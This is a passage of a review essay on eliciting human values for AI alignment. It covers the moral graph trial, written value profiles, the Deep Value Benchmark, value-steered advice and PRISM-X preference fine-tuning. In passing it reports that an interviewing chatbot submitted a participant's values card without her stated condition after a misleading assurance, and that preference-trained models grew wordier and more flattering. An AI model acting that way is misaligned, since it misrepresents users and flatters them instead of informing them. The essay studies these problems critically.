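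To infer preferences from behaviour, a researcher also has to assume how people make mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out absurd ones, such as a person consistently acting against her own preferences. Preferences also change, sometimes because of the AI. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, it cannot distinguish a system that respects its users from one that succeeds by changing what they want.

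Preferences have a good defence, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that the theory behind them has been "wildly successful" in economics. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, a utility function can represent them, whatever their source. Moral reasons can therefore shape a utility function as easily as tastes can. A defender can handle the picket line by treating "a train during a strike" and "a train on an ordinary day" as different options with different utilities. This works in principle, but every circumstance that might matter adds more options, and a model needs the traveller's reason to identify which ones matter.

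Preferences also leave less room for the researcher's own views, because a researcher can record a choice between two responses exactly as the person made it, while an interviewer has to interpret what the person said. The moral graph also relies on comparisons, since participants judge pairs of values much as raters judge pairs of responses. The case against preferences is strongest when a developer treats them as a complete statement of what people value. They remain good evidence, and a developer who trains a model on values cards would still need people to judge its responses to know whether the cards had worked.

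Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing preferences with standards for each social role an AI fills, such as that of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake would negotiate these standards. The moral graph is one way to collect material for them.

### From interview to graph

Participants in the trial chose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the 6 January rioters used. Each participant then told a chatbot based on GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider in its response.

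Many people begin with a rule or a slogan. The chatbot was told to ask what they attend to in similar choices, what good thing the rule protects, when they had lived by the value themselves, or what someone they admire would attend to. It also had to check that what they named was more than a means to an end. Another prompt turned the conversation into a values card, which participants could edit until they were satisfied. 97% of participants arrived at a card.

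Different people often describe the same value, so the system compared each new card with those already in the collection before showing it to anyone. It found the cards with the most similar lists and used a language model to judge whether they were interchangeable. Two cards matched only if someone following one list would attend to exactly the same things as someone following the other. If a new card matched, its participant saw the existing card and said how well it fitted. Afterwards, 95% of participants said their merged card represented them well.

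To link the cards, GPT-4 then looked for pairs that might be better and worse versions of the same concern, and wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to the other. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser, answering "yes", "no" or "not sure". Klingefjord and colleagues count one value as wiser than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other or balance it with a further concern. For example, "Inspiring Discipline" and "Igniting Curiosity" both aim at a child's sense of achievement, and participants agreed that a parent who moved from the first to the second had become wiser. A move from curiosity to a healthy family environment would be a move to a different concern.

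The system added a link when most voters agreed that a change was a gain in wisdom. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the first report on the trial, adds that the system dropped a link if a substantial minority favoured the opposite direction or the answers were too scattered. (Klingefjord and Edelman work at the institute, and OpenAI funded the trial.) Each link applies to a context, such as advising someone in distress.

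To find the winning card for a context, the system used PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. A card scores highly if other high-scoring cards link to it. The following example is invented. A user asks what to do about her father, who has early dementia and wants to keep driving. Interviews produce three cards:

- **Keep everyone safe** attends to signs that his driving endangers someone.
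- **Hear him out** attends to what driving means to him and what he fears losing.
- **Plan it together** attends to limits he would set for himself while he still can.

Fifteen people vote on each possible change.

| Change | Yes | No | Not sure | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone safe → Hear him out | 13 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Hear him out → Plan it together | 11 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Keep everyone safe → Plan it together | 7 | 6 | 2 | No |

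In the standard version of PageRank, every card has the same base score, here 1, and passes on 85% of its total through its outgoing links:

Keep everyone safe = 1

Hear him out = 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85

Plan it together = 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57

"Plan it together" wins, although "Hear him out" has more votes on its incoming link, because the score for "Plan it together" includes indirect support from people who preferred "Hear him out" to "Keep everyone safe". But voters who compared "Plan it together" with "Keep everyone safe" directly were almost evenly divided. The result depends on the assumption that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues say that this seems to hold for at least one step but needs more research.

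### The trial with 500 Americans

The sample matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The participants produced 85 distinct cards and 100 links in total, and half of them finished within 15 minutes. They responded favourably to survey questions afterwards.

| Result | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Felt well represented by the process | 89.1% |
| Thought their card had a fair position in the graph | 89% |
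| Gained respect for other participants | 75.2% |
| Said the process clarified their thinking | 71% |
| Learned something about other people's values | 70.3% |

For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues ran two exercises in the style of Collective Constitutional AI, each with 300 people. The moral graph scored higher on every relevant question. This control is useful, but the moral graph participants had a personal conversation about their experiences while the others voted on short statements, so people may have been rating the attention they received.

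Republicans and Democrats both endorsed the values they had submitted and said they would trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT. Republicans were more positive on both points, while Democrats gained more respect for other participants. The institute also found cases where a Republican voted for one value and a Democrat for another, but both judged a third value wiser than their own. These cases show that agreement is possible, but not how common it is.

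The institute's figures on contested links are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Of 71 possible links with enough votes to judge, it dropped only 2 for disagreement about direction. But GPT-4 had picked the pairs because one card could plausibly improve on the other, and every voter had read a story that presented the change as progress. There were also few votes per link. If 500 people judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, or at most about 15 for each of the 100 links. With seven or eight voters from each side, a political split could easily go unnoticed.

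Klingefjord and colleagues also report that the graph contained only one small cycle, in which a chain of wiser values leads back to its starting point. This is weaker evidence of coherence than it sounds, because 85 cards can have 84 links between them without forming a cycle. The graph had only 100 links, so there were few places where a contradiction could have shown up.

One test checked whether the graph ranks the values of people with relevant experience higher. A language model identified 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant said she had had an abortion or considered one. These participants expressed "Informed Autonomy" most often, in 22% of the conversations. As votes accumulated, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes. The method should produce this result, but the test covers only one value in one scenario.

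### What endorsement can validate

People interviewed about their values may endorse the resulting description because the interviewer led them towards it. Klingefjord and colleagues publish a complete interview that illustrates this risk.

The participant, a Christian, first said that the girl should not have an abortion because it would be murder. When the chatbot asked about her own life, she recalled once thinking that she was pregnant and said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself at the time. The chatbot then proposed a card, "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot told her that the card would not guide conversations with all users, but she still said no. When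 it asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot then submitted the card without her condition.

Klingefjord and colleagues present this as a success because the interview uncovered what she attends to in life behind an ideological statement. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a later paper on richer models of value, likewise credits the method with filtering out slogans. But her condition was a sincere conviction about which religion is true, the part of her view that other participants would have been most likely to reject. The card is easier to agree with because it omits that conviction. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading, since the graph is meant to guide a model that everyone uses.

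Even a neutral conversation with a language model can affect what people say they value. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with three commercial models led participants to prioritise openness to change and self-enhancement more, and conservation and self-transcendence less. The shift had faded by the next task. In the moral graph trial, people approved their cards and answered the survey right after talking to a chatbot, so some of their approval may have been equally short-lived. The published examples of wiser values fit the same pattern. Curiosity (self-direction in Schwartz's inventory) beat discipline (conformity), and "Faith-anchored personal growth" became the winning value on religion. People may really consider these values wiser, but a few examples are not enough to distinguish that from the effect of the interviewer and its stories.

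Klingefjord and colleagues reply that a values card is hard to fake, because only someone who has lived by a value knows what to attend to. They also found that people whose first answers were more ideological felt just as well represented as everyone else. They would expect those people to object if the chatbot were imposing its views. However, when nearly everyone answers favourably, the answers vary too little for a correlation to show much. People who feel understood after a pleasant conversation may also not notice what the card leaves out.

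Two of their results suggest that participants may have been easy to satisfy. If some 485 people arrived at a card and only 85 distinct cards remained, roughly four in five must have ended up with a card that originated with someone else. 95% were happy with their merged card, which could mean that people share many values or that they accept any card that comes close. In another step, participants chose which of several cards would be wise to apply to their scenario. They chose cards written for that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards generalize, but cards too general to fit one situation better than another would produce the same figures.

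Decoys could help decide between these readings. *AI and My Values* (2026) used them to test value profiles that a language model had drawn from people's conversations with a chatbot. For each of five scenarios, participants rated how much four unlabelled responses sounded like them. One response drew on their chat history and another on their answers to a values questionnaire. The other two came from a persona with opposite values and a random persona. The moral graph trial had no such blind comparison. Its participants could see which card was theirs, and which ones others had judged more or less wise, when they rated whether their card's position was fair.

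An appendix to the moral graph paper overstates that last result. It treats the 89% who found their card's position fair as evidence that people with a "less wise" value endorsed the winning value over their own. But a person can accept a vote as fair and still think the majority is wrong, as losers of elections often do.

Klingefjord and colleagues concede that GPT-4's stories could bias the votes, and suggest replacing them with accounts of changes that users have actually gone through. The problem will matter more if, as they hope, a superintelligent AI adds new values and links to the graph while people check its moral reasoning. The institute notes that this would work only if an AI could not write convincing reasoning for arbitrary changes. A simple way to start testing that would be to have some participants read an equally polished story about the opposite change.

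### From cards to answers

People who agree on a card may still disagree about an actual response. One of the cards on abortion is about whether ChatGPT can help the girl find people with more wisdom and life experience. A conservative might picture a pastor and a liberal a counsellor at a clinic, and each could object if ChatGPT suggested the other's choice. The institute accepts that people will always disagree about exact responses and says that they agree more when the question is "slightly more abstract". Some of the consensus may therefore come from the level of abstraction. Klingefjord and colleagues answer that their cards are still far more specific than constitutional principles. The institute also acknowledges that participants judged only the process, and expects satisfaction to fall once a graph has consequences that some people dislike.

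Evidence from another kind of interview suggests that it is hard to predict what people will choose from what they say. Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, had a language model interview 46 adults, who then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted their answers with 40.0% accuracy from the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants was 40.7% accurate. Follow-up questions tailored to the person did no better than fixed ones.

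The interviews did raise the share of people whose personality type the model could identify, from 33% to 54%. But Su and colleagues used another model to examine the wrong predictions and found that in 85% of cases nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. They conclude that such interviews reveal traits rather than the policies by which people decide. Values cards might do better, because they come from questions about one situation and record what a person attends to in it. Nobody seems to have checked whether a person's card predicts which of two responses they would choose.

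A more direct test would be to train a model on a moral graph and compare its responses blind with those of an ordinary model. So far there has only been a demonstration, in which one of the researchers talked to a version of GPT-4 about a child who refused to take his Ritalin. The model looked up suitable cards before each response. In 2024 Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were fine-tuning a model on a larger graph and would soon know whether users preferred it, but they do not appear to have published a result.

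The closest thing to such a model is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model released in 2024. Its developers fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to mark which parts of a response reflect which consideration, so that users can see the values being applied. A language model generated both the considerations and the responses in the training data, so WiseLLama-8B uses the format of the values card without the participants' interviews or votes. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord had promised an academic paper along with the model and its data, but the model has no accompanying paper and the project's final report contains no results. The institute asked 78 people to evaluate the model's responses and described the findings as encouraging but inconclusive.

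## Value profiles: describing a person in words from their past ratings

Interviews take participants' time, but many organisations already have records of what people liked, disliked or found offensive. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn such records into short written descriptions of people's values. They then tested how well another model could predict a person's other ratings from the description. On the four largest of their six datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the ratings. But the people described never saw their descriptions, and a description can predict someone's ratings well while being wrong about their values.

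### From ratings to a profile and back

Suppose a woman has marked forty online comments as hateful or acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues would give some of these ratings to one model, the encoder, and prompt it to describe the values behind them. The output is a value profile, a list of phrases such as "Profanity tolerance" and "Discomfort with stereotyping". A second model, the decoder, receives the profile and a comment the encoder did not see, and assigns a probability to each rating the woman could give.

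The best profiles came from prompting Gemini 1.5 Pro as the encoder. The researchers trained only the decoder, a small Gemma 2 model. If they had trained the two together, the encoder might have learned to write in a code that helped the decoder but that people could not understand. They trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so it could not succeed by memorising particular people.

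For comparison, they trained other versions of the decoder without the profile. One received the past ratings themselves, and another received demographic facts such as country, religiosity or political affiliation. A third received no information about the person, so it could only predict how people in general would answer.

### How much information a profile keeps

The decoder's loss on a rating is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The loss is zero if the decoder was certain and right, and it grows as that probability falls. Sorensen and colleagues define usable information as the drop in the average loss on held-out ratings when the decoder receives information about the person:

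usable information = average loss without the information - average loss with it

As an invented example, suppose the average loss is 1.00 when the decoder gets no information about the raters, 0.80 when it gets their past ratings, and 0.85 when it gets profiles written from those ratings. The ratings reduce the loss by 0.20 and the profiles reduce it by 0.15, so the profiles keep 0.15/0.20 = 75% of the usable information in the ratings.

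A profile can keep a high percentage of the information and still improve prediction only slightly. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 1.00 means the decoder typically gave the right answer a probability of 37%, a loss of 0.85 means 43%, and a loss of 0.80 means 45%. The profiles in this example keep three-quarters of the information, but most of the uncertainty about the raters' answers remains. Some of it may come from raters contradicting themselves, but the main results include no self-consistency baseline to show how much.

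The measure also depends on the decoder, which is why the information is called "usable". A profile written from a set of ratings cannot contain more information about the person than the ratings do, but a decoder may be able to use a short description more effectively than a long list of examples. A stronger decoder might get more out of the examples, which would lower the share of usable information that profiles keep.

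### What predicts people's ratings

The six datasets cover judgements on which people reasonably differ.

| Dataset | What the ratings are about | Raters | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | US opinion survey questions | 10,000 | 731,000 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 |
| DICES | Whether chatbot conversations are toxic | 160 | 65,000 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Whether comments are hate speech | 864 | 37,000 |
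| PRISM | Which of two chatbot responses is better | 1,400 | 8,000 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion questions | 259 | 3,100 |

Past ratings generally predicted new ratings best, followed by profiles and then demographics. On each of the four large datasets, predictions using Gemini's profiles were significantly better than predictions made with no information about the person, and the profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the past ratings. Profiles written by the smaller Gemma models improved predictions on three of the four, but not on DICES. The results for PRISM and Habermas-Likert are much noisier because these datasets are small.

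The "raters" that Sorensen and colleagues took from ValuePrism are values, rights and duties, not people, so describing one means inferring the name of a principle from the verdicts it implies. The large-sample evidence about real people therefore comes from three other datasets.

Demographic facts usually gave only a small, statistically insignificant gain, even when the decoder received all of them at once. Knowing someone's age, sex and country did little to help predict which comments that person would find hateful. The exception was OpinionQA, where demographics predicted answers better than the profiles did because they included political affiliation and many of the questions were political. Political affiliation is unusual among demographic facts because people choose it largely to match their opinions. Using demographics and profiles together generally gave the best predictions, so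 each contained information that the other lacked.

Past ratings outperform profiles, which is a reason to skip the summary and give the model the ratings themselves. Builders of simulated persons do something similar when they give a model hundreds of someone's survey answers. But a summary can be read by the person it describes, and few people could look through forty of their own ratings and tell what a model will conclude from them.

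### Eight profiles may be enough

Sorensen and colleagues also used profiles to sort people into groups. They picked 100 profiles at random and calculated how well the decoder would predict every person's ratings from each one. They then searched for a small set of profiles that would keep the total loss low when each person was assigned the best-fitting profile in the set. Unlike most clustering methods, this works even if no two people have rated the same items.

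With only two profiles to choose from, the method kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. One DICES profile described people with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described people who react strongly to potential harm. Each group mixed people from different demographic categories. On OpinionQA, one group was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, although the encoder received no demographic information. Profile groups also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic category, such as country for DICES or ideology for OpinionQA.

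On both datasets, eight profiles did about as well as giving each person their own profile. This could help privacy, because a system could store a group number instead of a personal description. But if a person's own profile predicts no better than one of eight written for other people, its personal details add nothing that the test can detect, and they could be wrong without lowering the score. On the other two large datasets, clustering kept a smaller share of the information (at least 20%), so individual details may matter more there, though the search may also have missed better groups.

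### Written descriptions and clicks

Text can also contain information that a record of behaviour lacks. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared three representations of the same users: a table of the items each user had interacted with, a free-form text describing the user's preferences, and readable features that a language model extracted from that text. They argue that people form preferences about the features of items rather than the items themselves, so a click is an indirect sign of what someone wants.

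When a user had little history, predictions from the text were far more accurate than those from collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what similar users liked. The text remained competitive as the history grew. The table of extracted features kept most of the text's predictive value, and combinations of the three representations performed best. Cruz and colleagues therefore argue for collecting words as well as clicks. Their results concern prediction, so they don't show whether users would have recognised themselves in the texts.

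Written profiles are already in commercial use. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a Spotify system that generates descriptions of listeners' tastes from their behaviour and optional feedback, and reports that the company has deployed it to millions of users. Listeners could steer the system by saying what they wanted, but it had trouble with negation and short-term changes in taste. The paper presents the profiles as an addition to numerical models of behaviour.

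### Value or surface feature?

Sorensen and colleagues did not ask people whether their profiles fitted them, and list this as future work. They warn that several values could explain the same ratings, so the encoder may pick one arbitrarily.

The researchers did check that the wording of a profile affects predictions in a sensible way. In one example, the question was whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, and the decoder made almost opposite predictions for a profile that put the collective good first and one that emphasised individual liberty. Gemini had to match each prediction to its profile, and across the six datasets it was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The decoder evidently responds to what a profile means. But the researchers had chosen the profiles whose predictions differed most, and a meaningful profile can still describe the person inaccurately.

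Held-out ratings also can't settle whether the encoder found the right value. Suppose the woman who rated comments objects to those that demean a group of people, and most of these contain swearing. An encoder might describe her as disliking profanity. This profile would predict most of her other ratings correctly, because demeaning content and swearing tend to occur together in the rest of the collection too. The mistake would show only if she rated a friendly comment full of swear words, or a polite one that demeans immigrants.

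*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) is a test that deliberately creates such cases. It first shows a model a series of choices in which a user always prefers options that combine a certain value with a certain surface feature. It then swaps the features and has the model predict what the user will choose.

| Stage | First option | Second option | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
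| Examples | Avoids harm, uses formal language | Acts justly, uses informal language | Always the first |
| Test | Avoids harm, uses informal language | Acts justly, uses formal language | For the model to predict |

A model that attributes the earlier choices to avoiding harm will predict the first option in the test, while one that attributes them to formal language will predict the second. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so a model that always follows the surface feature scores 0 and one that guesses scores about 0.5.

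The values were six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as keeping faith and repairing past wrongs, and five of Schwartz's value types. The options described AI assistants in eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance. In one legal example, a user chooses between two tools for analysing contracts. One minimises harm to individuals and adapts to its user, while the other corrects its past errors and always works the same way.

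Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 answered 12,000 questions each. Their average score was 0.30, and every model scored significantly below 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest score in the main comparison, 0.40, and GPT-4.1 mini the lowest, 0.23. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. The models' score was closest to 0.5 on tradition, at 0.51. Keeping faith and self-improvement were among the values they followed least.

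Changing the prompt had modest effects. Explicitly telling the models to generalize from the deeper value raised the average to 0.33. Having them reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, and the reasoning often mentioned the surface features. This matters for value profiles because an encoder also has to explain someone's choices in words. The benchmark did not test profile-writing, but its results give no reason to think that writing an explanation first would solve the problem.

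### Is following the surface feature a mistake?

The examples in the benchmark cannot show which explanation is correct. A user who picked the formal, harm-avoiding assistant forty times may care about harm, formality or both. More examples of the same kind would not help even a perfect reasoner, so it is unsurprising that scores were 0.31 with five examples and 0.30 with forty. The low scores do show that the models favour surface features, such as formality, when the evidence supports both explanations equally.

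Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the reasonable prediction does not always follow the value. They also call the perfect link between value and feature a worst case, since in real data the two would sometimes not occur together. For these reasons, they suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

The researchers checked their materials with people. Crowdworkers distinguished deep values from shallow preferences with 70% accuracy across all the candidates, and with 90% accuracy after the researchers kept only the best shallow preferences. In 200 trials, participants who knew which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice 91% of the time. In 210 trials, participants matched options to the values and features they were meant to express with 98% accuracy.

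None of these checks had people infer a user's reason from examples alone, as the models did. People might follow the value more often, or they might also notice the formal language first. Without that comparison, we know that 0.30 is low relative to guessing, but not whether it is low relative to human judgement. Models did well on the checks when they were given the values explicitly, which suggests that they struggle to work out which value is behind a series of choices. An encoder has to do this when it writes a profile.

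### Letting people correct the profile

The obvious way to find out whether a woman objects to insults or to swearing is to ask her. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) did this while learning people's preferences. They start from the same difficulty, that options differ in many ways at once. Someone who picks one university over another probably cares about class sizes rather than the alphabetical order of the names, but nothing in a standard choice model favours the first explanation.

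The method uses a language model to list reasons for choosing either option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into a few dimensions. One dimension for films runs from emotionally neutral to highly emotional, and one for moral dilemmas runs from public to private. For each dimension, the method finds the corresponding direction in a model's numerical representation of the options. The choice model can then learn weights on ten named dimensions instead of thousands of unnamed ones.

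After each choice, a participant sees what the system would infer from it. In one version, she keeps or removes each inference. In the other, she can move it to a different category, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The system then looks for weights that explain her choices while staying close to the weights implied by her corrections.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films. Restricting the choice model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of held-out choices, and using people's corrections could improve them further. In direct comparisons, participants preferred the resulting profiles and judged their predictions more accurate. Together these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because people may favour a profile they helped to write, but that cannot explain why it predicts choices they had not yet discussed.

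Participants can accept, remove or adjust the inferences on the screen, but they cannot add their real reason if it is missing from the ten dimensions. A language model generated those dimensions to explain why people choose as they do, so unusual reasons are the most likely to be missing.

*CLEAR* (2026), a design for recommendation systems, separates behavioural evidence from the user's endorsement. The system shows an inferred interest only if the user's history contains enough events to support it, and the user separately reviews whether the description is right. Interests that users add themselves need no supporting history, because people can want things they have never clicked on.

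### Steering a model with a person's values

A developer can also ask people to report their values directly instead of inferring them. In *ValuePilot*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 40 people rate the importance of six values, including curiosity, security and fairness, from 0 to 1. A model trained to score how far an action serves each value then ranked possible actions in household scenarios. Luo and colleagues report that its choices matched people's better than those of several large language models, including GPT-5. They assume that people give moderate ratings even when they feel strongly, so the system still adjusts what people report, converting a rating of 0.7 to 0.88 and one of 0.3 to 0.12.

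*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) uses numerical profiles from a questionnaire, rather than text, to change the advice a model gives. A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans completed a 57-item version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire, which scores 19 values, and the researchers picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible. They tested these on scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a conflict between values. Such conflicts appear common, since the researchers found one in 25% of requests for personal advice in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

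Most of a person's 19 values are irrelevant to a given question, so the system selects two to emphasise. It multiplies the person's score on each value, measured relative to their own average, by the value's relevance to the question (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose a woman asks whether to leave a steady job near her ageing parents for one abroad. She scores 0.8 for benevolence (relevance 1), 1.2 for security (relevance 0.5) and -0.5 for stimulation (relevance 1), so the products are 0.8, 0.6 and -0.5. The system therefore prompts the model to emphasise benevolence and security and to give less weight to stimulation.

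A second model rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values. The table gives the average rank correlation between those ratings and the person's priorities, and an automatic 1-to-5 rating of the response's logic. The results are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

| Information or training | Correlation with the person's priorities | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
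| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values in the prompt, plus fine-tuning | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics made almost no difference, as in most of Sorensen and colleagues' datasets. Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them, and a larger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, showed the same pattern. Fine-tuning a small add-on for each value with direct preference optimisation brought responses closest to people's priorities but gave the lowest logic score in the table.

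Human readers noticed a much smaller change. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people rate how strongly responses expressed particular values on a scale from 1 to 6. Adding selected values to the prompt raised the average rating of those values from 4.44 to 4.62 (a reported gain of 0.19, p = .031). Ratings of other values barely changed, so the prompt did affect the intended ones. But the gain is less than 4% of the scale's range, and a reader would have trouble noticing it in a single response. The researchers did not run this test on the fine-tuned responses, which might have shown a larger effect.

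For individual responses, human and automatic ratings of value expression had a correlation of 0.48. This agreement is moderate, so the automatic scores in the table could, to a considerable extent, reflect something people would not see.

Agreement about logic was far lower. In a separate study, 52 people rated 299 responses. Agreement between two people rating the same response was 0.10, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic judge's agreement with people was 0.21. Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that this is about twice the agreement between people. However, agreeing slightly better with such inconsistent ratings is weak support for a judge. Averages are more dependable because individual differences partly cancel out. People and the automatic judge both gave unsteered responses the highest average and fine-tuned ones the lowest, though people penalised the fine-tuned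 responses less, giving them an average of 3.88 compared with the judge's 3.41.

In the value-expression study, Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured whether responses express a value rather than whether the person who holds it finds the advice better, because someone's opinion of a response also depends on its style and quality. As a result, nobody in the study judged whether a response reflected their own priorities. Blind ratings with decoys, like those in *AI and My Values*, could test this.

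Steering also worked worst for self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, and best for values centred on care for others. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' default training makes them cautious and considerate, which steering towards ambition has to counteract. A person who wants frank advice on getting ahead would then get responses that reflect her values less faithfully than someone who wants to help her neighbours would, even if both had filled in the same questionnaire.

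Better steering would carry a risk, because advice that fits a person's values is also likely to be more persuasive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling users when a system has tailored a response to their values and letting them withdraw consent. Consent is harder to get when a system infers values from old ratings, because people who rated comments or songs may not have expected anyone to draw conclusions about their morals. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it may be better for people to create their own profiles, for instance through interviews, so they can decide what to reveal.

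## PRISM and PRISM-X: asking the same people again two years later

For PRISM-X, published in May 2026, Kirk and colleagues trained language models on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbot responses in late 2023. They then invited the same people back to judge the results, which raters rarely get to see. The 530 who returned preferred the models trained on ratings to a generic one. But the model personalised to each individual did little better than the one trained on everyone's ratings together, and both had become wordier and more flattering.

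### What PRISM recorded about each person

Most datasets of ratings contain little information about the raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Its participants were English speakers born in 75 countries, and included samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly matched the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The full sample still leaned towards White, Western and educated people.

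Participants first completed a survey. They gave demographic details, described how an AI should behave and what principles guided their own lives, and used sliders to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model. Most agreed that it should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. But scores for whether it should reflect their values averaged 54 and were spread across the scale.

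Each person was then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid it so that people wouldn't anchor on earlier numbers. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two alternative responses to each later message. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about 46 ratings per person.

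Afterwards, participants rated possible reasons for their choice of model, such as how well written its response was. These ratings correlated only weakly with what the same people had said was important in the survey. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues caution that the topics, the models or the design of the task could explain the mismatch. For example, someone who cares about creativity has little reason to reward it in an answer about tax.

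### Four models, judged blind

Kirk and colleagues prepared four models for the second study, which took place in September 2025. The first three and some versions of the fourth were based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta.

- The **generic** model was Llama as Meta released it.
- The **pooled** model had further training on the PRISM ratings, with no information about who gave which rating.
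- The **personalised** model had training on the same ratings, plus a learned set of numbers for each person.
- The **prompted** model had no extra training but received a written description of the user.

The researchers assigned one of two forms of the description at random. One contained only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. The other added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's statements, old conversations and ratings, much like the value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues. The prompted model was the same size as the other models for some participants and the larger 70B version of Llama for the rest.

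Participants went through four rounds. Three repeated the types of conversation from 2023, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the training data had not covered as a separate type. In each round, the participant wrote one opening message, saw the four models' responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked with all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription. The models' on-screen positions were random.

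### How preference fine-tuning works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind the pooled model, applies the choice model to pairs of responses. The difference in worth between the two is the margin M, which measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response:

M = log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] - log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)]

loss = -log σ(βM)

The symbols have the following meanings:

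- x is the prompt, y₁ is the response the person preferred, and y₂ is the other response.
- π(y₁|x) is the probability that the model in training would produce y₁ in reply to x, and π₀(y₁|x) is the probability that the starting model would have done so.
- M is zero before training and grows as y₁ gains probability relative to y₂.
- σ is the logistic function from the choice model, which turns βM into a predicted probability that the person prefers y₁.
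- β is a positive constant, 0.5 in this study.

Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss over all pairs. Suppose that after some training, the model is twice as likely as at the start to produce y₁ and half as likely to produce y₂. Then M is log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39, and βM is 0.69. The predicted probability rises from 50% before training to 67%, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41.

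The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. In this example, the odds of y₁ over y₂ rose fourfold. If β were 0.1, they would have to rise about a thousandfold for the formula to predict the same 67%. A larger β therefore lets the model fit people's choices with smaller changes, which helps it keep its general abilities.

The formula uses only which of the two responses was rated higher. A pair that someone rated 95 and 10 counts the same as a pair rated 51 and 50, so the strength of opinion that PRISM recorded is lost. The formula also leaves out the reason for a preference. If people often choose the longer of two responses, training makes long responses more likely, whether people wanted the extra information or were merely impressed by it.

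### Ten numbers for each person

The personalised model uses an extension of DPO that Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) proposed in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. (Leqi is also an author of PRISM-X.) The margin now depends on the user, and the loss has two parts:

loss = -α log σ(βM(u)) - (1 - α) log σ(βM(u₀))

Here u is the person who made the choice, and M(u) is the margin when the model receives that person's vector of learned numbers in front of the prompt. The generic user u₀ has one vector shared by everyone. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the personal part. Kirk and colleagues set it to 0.5, so the personal and generic parts counted equally.

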